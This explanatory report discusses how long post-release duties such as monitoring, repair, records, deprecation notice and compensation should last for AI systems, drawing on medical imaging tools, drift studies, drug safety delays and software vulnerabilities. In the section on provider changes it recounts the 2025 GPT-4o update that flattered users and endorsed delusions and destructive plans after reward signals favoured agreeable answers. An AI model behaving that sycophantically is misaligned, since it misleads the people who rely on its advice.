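# How Long Obligations on Deployed AI Systems Should Last After Release

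## What does a company still owe after releasing an AI system?

A company that releases an AI system still has some obligations to its customers and to the people the system affects. It may have to monitor the system's performance, report accidents, fix security flaws, keep records, warn customers before withdrawing the system, and pay for injuries. Lawmakers took most of these duties and their time limits from older rules for medical devices, software and manufactured goods. The duties start and end on different dates, and some can expire while the system is still in daily use.

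Software that reads chest X-rays is a good example. It takes a digital image and returns a score for the likelihood of disease, and the clinic picks a cut-off above which a patient gets a further test. Countries with few radiologists use it to screen for tuberculosis; some places have only one radiologist per million people, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026). Rich countries buy it too, and in 2023 NHS England put £21 million into AI for chest X-rays and chest CT scans in 66 hospital trusts (Ramsay, 2026).

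A buyer's right to run an AI program can outlast the maker's commitment to support it. *Economic analysis of different throughput scenarios and implementation strategies* (Bashir, Kik and colleagues, 2022) lists prices for four programs that process X-rays. Two of them, CAD4TB and InferRead, came with a perpetual licence for unlimited X-rays, but extensions of remote support and maintenance cost extra and ran for one or three years. The CAD4TB licence cost $12,750 and a three-year extension cost $11,475, which gave a clinic on a tight budget a reason to let the support lapse and keep using the program. Medical device hardware can also stay in use for 10 or even 30 years, while the software life that manufacturers set may be only a few months, according to an FBI notice reported in 24x7's *FBI Warns of Cyber Risks from Legacy Medical Devices*.

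Suppose a company releases a chest X-ray tool in January 2018 and sells the last copy in December 2022. Several hospitals still run it in December 2026, and the last one switches it off in June 2030. In March 2029 the tool misses a small tumour on a patient's X-ray, and the patient finds out in March 2031.

### Five duties

The company has to monitor the tool in use and report serious incidents to the authorities. Post-market monitoring, called post-market surveillance in device law, means systematically collecting and reviewing experience with a product in use. European Union lawmakers wanted providers to learn from that experience and correct faults in time, according to the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the EU's AI Act. The tool's age alone is a poor reason to stop monitoring it. The MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, ran a trial programme for AI devices,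 and its *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) warns that users may trust a device more, and check it less, as it proves reliable. A radiologist may be less likely to catch the tool's mistake in 2029 than the same mistake in 2018.

Repair covers both security holes and errors in reading the images. For security, the law sets a support period during which a manufacturer must deal with flaws and supply fixes. But new versions can create work for the hospital. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran an older and a newer version of one program on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive laboratory test for tuberculosis. With a cut-off of 0.217, the older version caught 90.4% of the positives and correctly cleared 45.8% of everyone else. At the same cut-off, the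 newer version caught 96.4% but cleared only 23.1%, and it would have sent 36.4% more people for laboratory tests. Raising the newer version's cut-off to 0.480 brought the results back to roughly the old level. A clinic that installs an update without advice on the cut-off may be worse off, and Codlin and colleagues complain that developers have given little such advice.

Records matter most when something went wrong years ago. The patient in the example needs to find out which version of the tool read the X-ray in 2029, how the company had tested that version, and whether other hospitals had complained about it. The company has most of the answers in its design files, test results and complaint logs, and the hospital has the rest. Since October 2024, British radiation rules have required hospitals to list the software that helps them interpret X-rays and similar images. *Post-deployment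 monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) sets out the required entries: the company, the brand, the current version, and the years in which the software was first installed and the current version went in. A hospital that overwrites the entry at each update will have lost its record of the 2029 version by 2031. The required entries also leave out the cut-off score, which made more difference than the change of version in the Ho Chi Minh City data.

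Deprecation, the announcement that access to an AI model will end, gives a hospital time to find a replacement before the model is retired. Replacing an X-ray program takes time to set up the new one as well as to sign a contract. To choose a cut-off, a research unit of the World Health Organization recommends that a clinic first screen patients without the software until it has enough data. Codlin and colleagues think clinics may have to repeat such work with each new version, and switching to a different product takes at least as much work. Clinics also have to pay for the replacement. In July 2026 the Clinton Health Access Initiative reported that many licences had expired and that screening programmes faced renewal prices beyond their domestic budgets.

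Unlike the other four duties, compensation requires nothing of the company until somebody makes a claim, which may happen long after those duties have ended. It may also be hard to establish who was at fault. In the NHS, a healthcare professional always makes the final reporting decision on the X-ray, according to *Information about the technologies* by NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the health service. The company could therefore argue that the radiologist, not the software, missed the tumour.

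### Five ways to fix the end of a duty

There are several ways for a rule to define how long a duty lasts, and they give quite different end dates for the X-ray tool. The lengths in the table are round figures, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| How the rule fixes the end | Length in the example | Date the duty ends |
|---|---|---|
| A term that ends unless renewed | Three years of support from December 2022, with no renewal | December 2025 |
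| A fixed term from release | Ten years from January 2018 | January 2028 |
| As long as anyone uses the system | Until the last hospital switches it off | June 2030 |
| A term from the last copy sold | Ten years from December 2022 | December 2032 |
| A term from the discovery of harm | Three years from March 2031 | March 2034 |

More than eight years separate the first date from the last, for one tool and one patient.

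A fixed term from release is the easiest to administer, because everyone knows from the first day when it will end, but it gives later buyers less cover. The hospital that bought the tool in January 2018 gets ten years, while the one that bought the last copy gets five years and a month. The X-ray of March 2029 falls outside the term for both.

Counting from the last copy sold gives every buyer at least the full ten years. But the company cannot know the end date while it is still selling, because each new sale moves it. It is also unclear what counts as a copy of software, since a hospital may install one purchase on several computers, and an update may replace the whole program.

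A duty that lasts as long as anyone uses the system follows the risk most closely. But it binds the company until the last hospital stops using the system, and the company may not know that this hospital is still running it. The duty also doesn't help much if the company fails first. A chest X-ray tool from the British firm Behold.ai went into use at Hemel Hempstead Hospital on 15 September 2023, according to a Royal College of Radiologists registry entry (2023). Sixteen months later the firm was in administration, a British insolvency procedure, according to Digital Health News' *Digital health startup Behold.ai enters administration* (2025).

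Compensation rules often count the limitation period, the time for bringing a claim, from when the injured person knew, or should have known, of the harm and its source, because people cannot claim for an injury they do not know about. On its own, this rule would leave the company open to claims indefinitely, so lawmakers often add an expiry period, a final cut-off counted from the product's release whether or not anyone knew of the harm. A ten-year expiry period would end in January 2028, fourteen months before the tool missed the tumour.

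Renewable terms are common in contracts. The agreements that the Clinton Health Access Initiative announced in July 2026 offer tuberculosis software for one year at $2,500 to $2,850 per X-ray unit, or for three years at $7,500, with updates and maintenance included. Support lasts as long as the buyer pays, so a missed budget round can end it even if nobody has judged that the tool no longer needs support. Buyers may also find it hard to tell which kind of term they have. An undated catalogue entry from the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, *CHEST X-RAY COMPUTER-AIDED DETECTION TB, CAD4TB 5000readings*, offers a "Perpetual license for 12 months".

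The five duties can end in different ways, and the best way to end each one depends partly on how late faults tend to appear.

### Provider and deployer

The provider is the company or person that develops an AI system or model and releases it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work (in the example, the hospital). According to *Post-Market Surveillance for AI in Medical Imaging*, the manufacturer has the main legal responsibility for surveillance but depends on radiologists to monitor performance and report incidents. The hospital has the pathology result that shows whether the tool was right, and it knows when it has bought a new scanner or its mix of patients has changed. The Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to check for all of these and to contact the vendor if performance changes.

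Only 29% of deployers using medical AI consider themselves familiar with the EU's requirements for devices and their surveillance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *12 key points to remember for AI deployment*, citing a paper by European radiologists. A provider may hear nothing from a hospital for years and assume its system is performing well.

The division of work between the two also shifts over time. In *Aging Technology, Emerging Threats*, Jump (2025) told a US congressional subcommittee that when a manufacturer ends support for a medical device, updates stop and responsibility for the cybersecurity risk passes to the hospital, which no regulation forbids to keep using the device. Jump runs a consultancy for device manufacturers, who benefit from this transfer, but acknowledges that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to manage the risk. Use of unsupported devices is common.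 In a 2026 survey by a security vendor, 28% of healthcare organisations ran devices past the end of support, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain*.

Contracts could settle some of these obligations before the sale. In September 2026, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up by the MHRA, recommended that sales contracts list both sides' risk controls and regulatory commitments. One aim, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, is to keep frontline staff from carrying the whole burden after deployment.

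### Hosted, downloaded and embedded models

A provider's options after release depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's own servers, so the provider can record its use, fix it for every customer at once, and withdraw it from all of them.

When the hospital downloads a model, it keeps a copy on its own computers. The provider can publish a fix, but the hospital has to install it. Unless the software sends reports back, the provider learns of errors only when someone reports them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run them, so the provider may not even have a list of users to warn.

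A model can also come inside a device, such as an X-ray machine or a small computer beside it. The provider may be able to update the model through a network connection or a technician's visit. Otherwise the device keeps the version it came with as long as the hardware works. The CAD4TB kit in the MSF catalogue is one such device, a mini-computer for offline use with version 4.10 of the software.

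One product can come in several of these forms. All four programs that Bashir and colleagues priced could run either in the cloud or offline on a box. If the provider fixes a fault, its cloud customers might get the repair the same day, while a box in a mobile screening van might never receive it. If the provider switches the tool off, cloud customers lose it that day, but the van can go on screening with software that nobody maintains. Central control also carries a risk. If a provider had moved every clinic overnight to the newer version that Codlin and colleagues tested, without changing the cut-off, laboratories could have faced over a third more tests the next morning. A rule that sets the same length of obligation for all three forms will be easy to meet for some copies and close to impossible for others.

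### Rules for products that leave the factory finished

Most of these periods come from rules for goods that are complete when they leave the factory. Counting from the day of release makes sense for a kettle, because the maker has finished its part, any design fault is already present, and most of what follows is wear. The UK commission found the same assumption in health regulation, where current approaches were "largely designed for products that are more static", as quoted by HTN. *Post-Market Surveillance for AI in Medical Imaging* points out that the drafters of EU device rules did not originally have adaptive algorithms in mind either.

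The word "adaptive" can mislead here, because many AI tools do not learn while in use. The chest X-ray programs that NICE evaluated all use fixed algorithms, which do not adjust to the data they process in clinical settings. Unless someone has updated it, a program that a hospital bought in 2022 is the same in 2026. But the scanner may be new, the patients may be older or sicker, and the staff may have stopped double-checking the score. Such changes in inputs, users or surroundings can affect the program's performance, which is called drift. A term of obligation that runs from the release date does not account for drift. Providers also alter the product after the sale through updates.

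MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) announced on 10 September that the commission had recommended monitoring AI devices throughout their working life instead of relying on a single approval. The announcement promised a formal government response but gave no date. Under such a rule, the company in the X-ray example would have to monitor its tool until June 2030. The rule alone would not settle how long the company must keep supplying repairs, or whether the patient who learns of the missed tumour in March 2031 can still claim.

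## How do AI systems change after release?

An AI system can change after release in four ways. The world can change while the model stays the same. The provider can change the model. Other people can add tools, memory or further training to it. Users can use it for new purposes or come to rely on it more. The provider chooses when to make its own changes and can record the date, but the other three kinds of change can happen without its knowledge.

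### The world changes around a fixed model

A model learns patterns from data up to some date and keeps applying them afterwards. Suppose a hospital model learned in 2022 that 10% of patients with certain test results suffer a kidney injury, and better care has since halved that rate. Unless someone retrains the model, it will still estimate those patients' risk at 10%. This kind of drift can also start when staff change how they record or send data.

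Researchers usually measure it in two ways. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually scored as the chance that a patient who goes on to have the illness gets a higher risk estimate than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the estimates match actual rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 20% fall ill. In the kidney example, the model could rank patients perfectly even if every risk estimate were twice what it should be.

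*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarises two older hospital examples. Davis and colleagues (2017) built several models of kidney injury from the records of patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. The models' score for ranking patients by risk stayed at about 0.75, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, became even less accurate. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The death rate it predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over that period, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

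In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models, their inputs or their cut-offs. The table gives the ranking score and the calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that high risk estimates are too high and low ones too low.

| System | Ranking score before use / first six months / later | Calibration slope before use / first six months / later |
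|---|---|---|
| A: patients getting worse on wards | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 |
| D: 30-day risk from CT and MRI scans | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration worsened within months while the ranking hardly changed, so a hospital that tracked only the ranking would have noticed late. The decline seems to have come mostly from disruptions in the flow of data. Calibration was worse in periods when more inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, were missing or late. Changes in patient demographics mattered little. These are associations in four systems at a single organisation, but they suggest that missing inputs could serve as a simple warning sign. A hospital can count them the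 same day, whereas confirmed diagnoses for system C took two to eight weeks to arrive.

An AI tool can also stop running because of changes around it. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms that the Mayo Clinic had built for its own use. Two of them dropped to zero runs a week. The first stopped because staff had changed the text label on a type of MRI scan, so the routing software no longer recognised the scans it should pass on. The second stopped because the clinic had changed its IT set-up. The team noticed from a weekly email with run counts. It repaired the first algorithm and retired the second, since an alternative was already in use.

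Language models face the same problem when the text they read changes. In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, researchers fine-tuned small models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) on radiology reports from 2017, then tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022, as the vocabulary, the patients' ages and the fracture rate shifted. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed fractures and false alarms. With the better training method, a model with about four billion parameters averaged 0.893, and its score typically varied by 0.055 between 90-day windows. A model with about one billion parameters averaged 0.750 and varied by 0.084.

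### Does every model get worse?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that performance declined in 91% of the cases they tested. They paired 32 datasets with four standard types of model, which gave 128 combinations. The datasets covered weather, flight delays, share prices and waiting times at hospital clinics. In each simulated deployment they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date *t*, tested it *d* days later, and compared the errors:

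relative error = MSE(*t* + *d*) / MSE(*t*)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. A relative error of 2 means the MSE has doubled since training.

A hospital cannot use the 91% figure to predict how many of its AI tools will decline. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about tools that analyse tissue samples, and treats degradation as a risk that may not materialise. Vela and colleagues tested fairly simple models on tasks such as predicting the next day's share price, and none of the models processed images or text. The error of some models was virtually unchanged for several years. On one dataset, a neural network predicted accurately for a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a form of linear regression stayed accurate.

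The type of model matters in hospitals too. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* summarises a study of readmissions by Iwagami and colleagues, in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 over time, while two methods built from decision trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. The ranking score of Kopanitsa's system C fell by only 0.02. A hospital therefore has to measure drift in each tool it uses rather than infer it from the tool's age.

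### Why a working tool can look like a failing one

Measuring drift is harder when clinicians act on a model's predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents this in 30 of them. Only 20 deteriorate, so the share of correct warnings appears to fall from 50% to 20%, even though the model has not become less accurate.

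Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how a model can appear less accurate when its warnings lead to treatment that prevents the predicted outcomes. When the warnings raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the records understated the share of cases the model caught by about 40% and the share of its warnings that were correct by about 65%. A hospital that took these figures at face value might abandon a useful model. It could get a fair comparison by withholding the warnings for some patients at random, but those patients might come to harm. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the treatment prevented and correcting the figures accordingly. In their simulations, the corrected figures were close to the true ones. However, the method needs a sound estimate of how well the treatment works. It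 also assumes that researchers have accounted for everything that affects both who gets treated and who recovers, which they cannot test.

Prevention could explain part of the decline in Kopanitsa's systems A and B, because staff could act on their warnings. The rate of transfers to intensive care in system A stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, which suggests the effect was small. Tools that find existing disease have less of this problem. If a chest X-ray tool flags a tumour and a biopsy confirms it, later treatment does not change the biopsy result.

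### The provider changes the model

The provider of a hosted model can retrain it, replace it, or change the filters and standing instructions around it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Engineers train an existing model on examples of good answers. They then have it produce its own answers, score these with several reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals they choose and the weight they give each one shape how the model behaves.

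On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

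OpenAI did not catch the problem before the release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

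By Friday the update had reached all users. People complained that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, and it even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version. By Tuesday 29 April free users had it back, and paying users were due to get it later that day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported. Although the episode lasted only about five days, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A fault harder to spot than gross flattery, such as a small rise in wrong medical advice, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

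Many changes to hosted models go unnoticed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to look for them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, then picks one. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted-model services and recorded the probabilities for the first piece of the answer. A lasting shift suggests the company has changed something. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per service per year. The rate was 2.2 at the hosting company Fireworks, while 19 OpenAI services showed no change in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether the answers got better or worse. Two of the companies the researchers contacted did not reply, and two would not share details.

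Customers cannot tell from a model's name whether it has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the nine providers examined, eight published release notes, but only two flagged changes that mattered for safety. None offered outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests.

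The differences between versions can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 in long conversations twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. An older comparison found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says this drop happened without any change of version, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the comparison used two openly different versions.

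Other hosted models have been fairly steady. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared the scores that chatbots gave to the same presidential actions 25 days apart. Scores from Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus changed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 by which they differed from other models' scores on a single day. Some of the change was random variation, and news may explain part of the rest, since the chatbots could search the web.

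### Other people add to the model

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers surround it with software, called a scaffold or harness, that can split a task into steps, let the model run code or search the web, store notes between sessions, and check its answers. The model's weights stay the same, but the system may be able to do things that the provider never saw in testing.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed early additions of this kind, along with fine-tuning, and worked out how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most additions improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

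For strong models on coding tasks, the gain from a better scaffold has since shrunk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared the best models in a basic scaffold with the best complete systems on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and then narrowed. The institute could not tell whether scaffolds now mattered less or the test had become too easy to show a difference. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of problems depending on the scaffold. The newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%.

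Scaffolds still make a difference to some recent models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a spread of 9.5 percentage points across scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.5. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), accuracy barely changed for two of three models, but the third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two. The choice of scaffold can also affect cost. Kimi K3, one of the two models whose accuracy barely changed, used twice as much text per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

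Weaker models can gain far more. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds for the small model GPT-5.4-mini, then tested it on four sets of questions about what people believe and want. The best scaffold raised its average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, sending each type of question to a suitable routine, and enforcing the answer format. On one of the four sets, the stronger models found rules that gave away the answers, so the gain there is weak evidence of better reasoning in general. Gemini-3.5-flash, which started out stronger, improved less.

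The experiment matters for older models because a newer model can write scaffolds for them. A model too weak to be dangerous at release could become more capable years later, when someone puts a better scaffold around the same weights. A provider's original tests may also be poor predictors of how the model performs with other scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared how the same models ranked under different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, agreement between the rankings was 0.85 on one benchmark and only 0.15 on another.

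Memory and fine-tuning can also have side effects. OpenAI has seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the model more sycophantic, though it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. Chauvin and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its answers on others.

### People use the system differently

People can start using a system for new purposes after release, even if its software stays the same. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Sycophancy is a more serious fault in a chatbot that advises on a divorce than in one that drafts emails. The UK AI Security Institute found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that people increasingly trusted AI agents with high-stakes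 tasks such as transferring assets.

In radiology, the new use may be the same task with less supervision. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses letting software report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find errors by comparing one reader's report with another's, and they lose that check when no radiologist reads the X-ray. The article suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal. Relying on staff to report incidents would probably not be enough, since they report few problems with medical devices.

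Even a tool whose accuracy never changes can lead to more missed tumours if, as the MHRA warned, users check it less over time. Suppose an X-ray tool misses 100 tumours a year, and radiologists who check carefully catch 80 of them. If they later catch only 40, the number of missed tumours rises from 20 to 60. Staff may also come to need the tool to keep up with their work. At the Mayo Clinic, specialists took a median of 19 minutes to prepare a 3D image of the brain and neck arteries when an algorithm had produced the first draft, and 44 minutes when it had failed. A clinic that plans its staffing around the shorter time will struggle if the tool is withdrawn.

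### What these changes imply for the length of a duty

Drift can begin late, so a short period of monitoring after release may end before the worst of it. Stable performance in the first year is weak evidence of how a system will perform in its fifth. The ranking score of Kopanitsa's system B fell by 0.01 in the first six months and by another 0.04 after that. One of the models that Vela and colleagues tested worked well for a year before it failed.

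An update creates a new risk on a known date, so the provider can plan for it and keep the old version ready in case it has to restore it. If the company in the chest X-ray example changes its tool in 2026, the hospital needs close monitoring of the tool in the following months, however well the 2018 version performed. This monitoring should last longer if faults take longer to appear. Whether the update also restarts any legal period is a separate question.

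Better scaffolds can appear at any time, and someone other than the provider may build them. The provider can retest its model with the latest scaffolds as long as it keeps a copy of the model. If the results are bad, it can restrict access to a hosted model but not to downloaded copies.

A change of use often has a clear date too, but the deployer, rather than the provider, knows it. When a hospital lets its X-ray tool report normal images on its own, the original safety tests no longer cover how the hospital uses it. A monitoring period that began at release might have expired by then, and the provider may never learn of the change unless the hospital has to report it.

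## How long do hidden faults take to come to light?

Some faults in an AI system are present at release but stay hidden for years. The longest records of delays like this come from medicines and ordinary software. Recalls of AI medical devices are more relevant, but most of those devices have been in use for only a few years.

### Medicines

The main trials behind a drug's approval usually enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors. Trials this small and short can miss rare or slow-developing side effects, which doctors may find only after the drug goes on sale.

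Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, traced 548 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1975 and 1999. They searched 26 annual volumes of a standard prescribing guide for new boxed warnings, which alert doctors to a risk of death or serious injury, and recorded when drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of the drug's introduction, and half of all warnings and withdrawals combined came within seven years.

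Later studies found medians from 2.2 to 12 years. In *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), Lasser's group extended its work to drugs approved up to 2009. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 until February 2017. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers cancer drugs approved through a faster procedure.

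| Study | Events counted | Drugs affected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues: 548 drugs | Boxed warnings and withdrawals | 10.2% | 7 years |
| Lasser's later study, as reported in The Hospitalist: 748 drugs | Boxed warnings | 15.2% | 12 years |
| Downing and colleagues: 222 drugs | Boxed warnings, withdrawals and FDA safety communications | 32.0% | 4.2 years to the first event |
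| *Postmarket Safety Actions*: 52 cancer drugs | All of these, plus milder label warnings | 69.2% | 2.2 years to the first event |

Much of the spread in these medians comes from differences in what the researchers counted. The two shortest are based only on the time to the first event for each drug, and the shortest also includes milder warnings. Anyone who quotes a typical delay therefore has to say how serious the faults were.

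All four studies also use the date of the official action, which may come well after the discovery. Lasser and colleagues give the example of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. A warning that stopping the drug suddenly could worsen heart disease appeared for timolol in 1983, for metoprolol in 1985 and for atenolol in 1987. Three other beta-blockers had no such warning. In these cases the risk was already public knowledge, and the delay was in extending the warning to similar drugs.

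### Why the medians are probably too short

Recent products make the typical delay look shorter than it is. Suppose a fifth of all drugs have a hidden fault, and half of these faults appear in the drug's first year and half in its eighth. A regulator reviews 100 drugs, 50 released ten years ago and 50 released two years ago. All 10 faults in the older drugs have appeared, but only 5 of the 10 in the newer drugs have. Two-thirds of the 15 faults the regulator knows about appeared in the first year, although the true share for all 20 is half.

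Lasser and colleagues corrected for this with a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which calculates the risk at each age using only the drugs that have reached that age, then combines the results. By the end of their study, 10.2% of the drugs had acquired a boxed warning or left the market, but the estimated share over 25 years was 20%. The longer median in the group's later study fits the same pattern, though part of the increase may be because that study left out withdrawals, which tend to happen early.

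Statistics cannot reveal faults that nobody reports. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that the FDA's voluntary reporting system receives reports of fewer than 10% of adverse drug reactions. If a product has few users, or its users have no easy way to report a problem, a lack of reported faults may only mean that nobody was looking for them.

### Security flaws in software

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,914 vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker can exploit, in 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser. It used version histories, which record when programmers changed each line of code, to estimate how long each flaw existed before somebody fixed it. Among the 5,436 flaws for which it estimated a lifetime, the median was 1,078 days, or just under three years, and the mean was 1,501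 days. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out across 1,171 flaws with known dates, where the average estimate was 117 days too high.

The median ranged across projects from 584.5 days for Chromium, the browser behind Google Chrome, to 3,236 days for Tcpdump, a tool that inspects network traffic. Part of the difference comes from the age of the code, since older code can contain older flaws.

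The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution:

share of flaws still in the code after *t* days = e^(−*t*/1,501)

Under this formula, a flaw that has survived eight years has the same chance of being found in the next year as one that has survived a single year, about 22%. About 30% of the flaws last more than five years, and 9% last more than ten. The formula fits well up to about 5,000 days. Because discoveries decline gradually, there is no natural point at which a manufacturer could say that the remaining flaws are too few to matter.

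These figures count only flaws that somebody found and fixed. One of the 11 projects was FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video, and its median was 845.5 days. When the study came out in 2022, FFmpeg also contained a flaw about twelve years old. That flaw is not in the data because no one noticed it until an AI model found it in 2026.

### Old flaws that AI models found in 2026

Anthropic tested the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on widely used software before giving it to selected companies. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they asked it to find a vulnerability in a program and then left it to read the code, run the program and test its own guesses. Many of the flaws it found were ten or twenty years old. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine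 remotely. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

The FFmpeg flaw began as a harmless mistake in 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. FFmpeg splits each video frame into slices and numbers them. If a frame has 65,536 slices, one of the numbers matches the value that means "no slice here", and the program writes data where it should not. Real videos use only a handful of slices per frame, too few to trigger the fault. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem.

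Other searches have found flaws of similar age. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (Schneier on Security, 2026) noted that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found severe flaws, some decades old, in programs that had been through years of automated testing. Carlini also used Anthropic's coding tool to find a flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for 23 years, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.

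Public records show the same thing on a larger scale. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found 6 to 11 times as many monthly reports of severe flaws at least ten years old from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase came from a general surge in reported flaws, though the share of old ones also rose. The researchers knew the age of most Linux kernel flaws but of only 2–3% of the others. Few reports name the tool that found the flaw, so nobody knows how much of the surge is due to AI.

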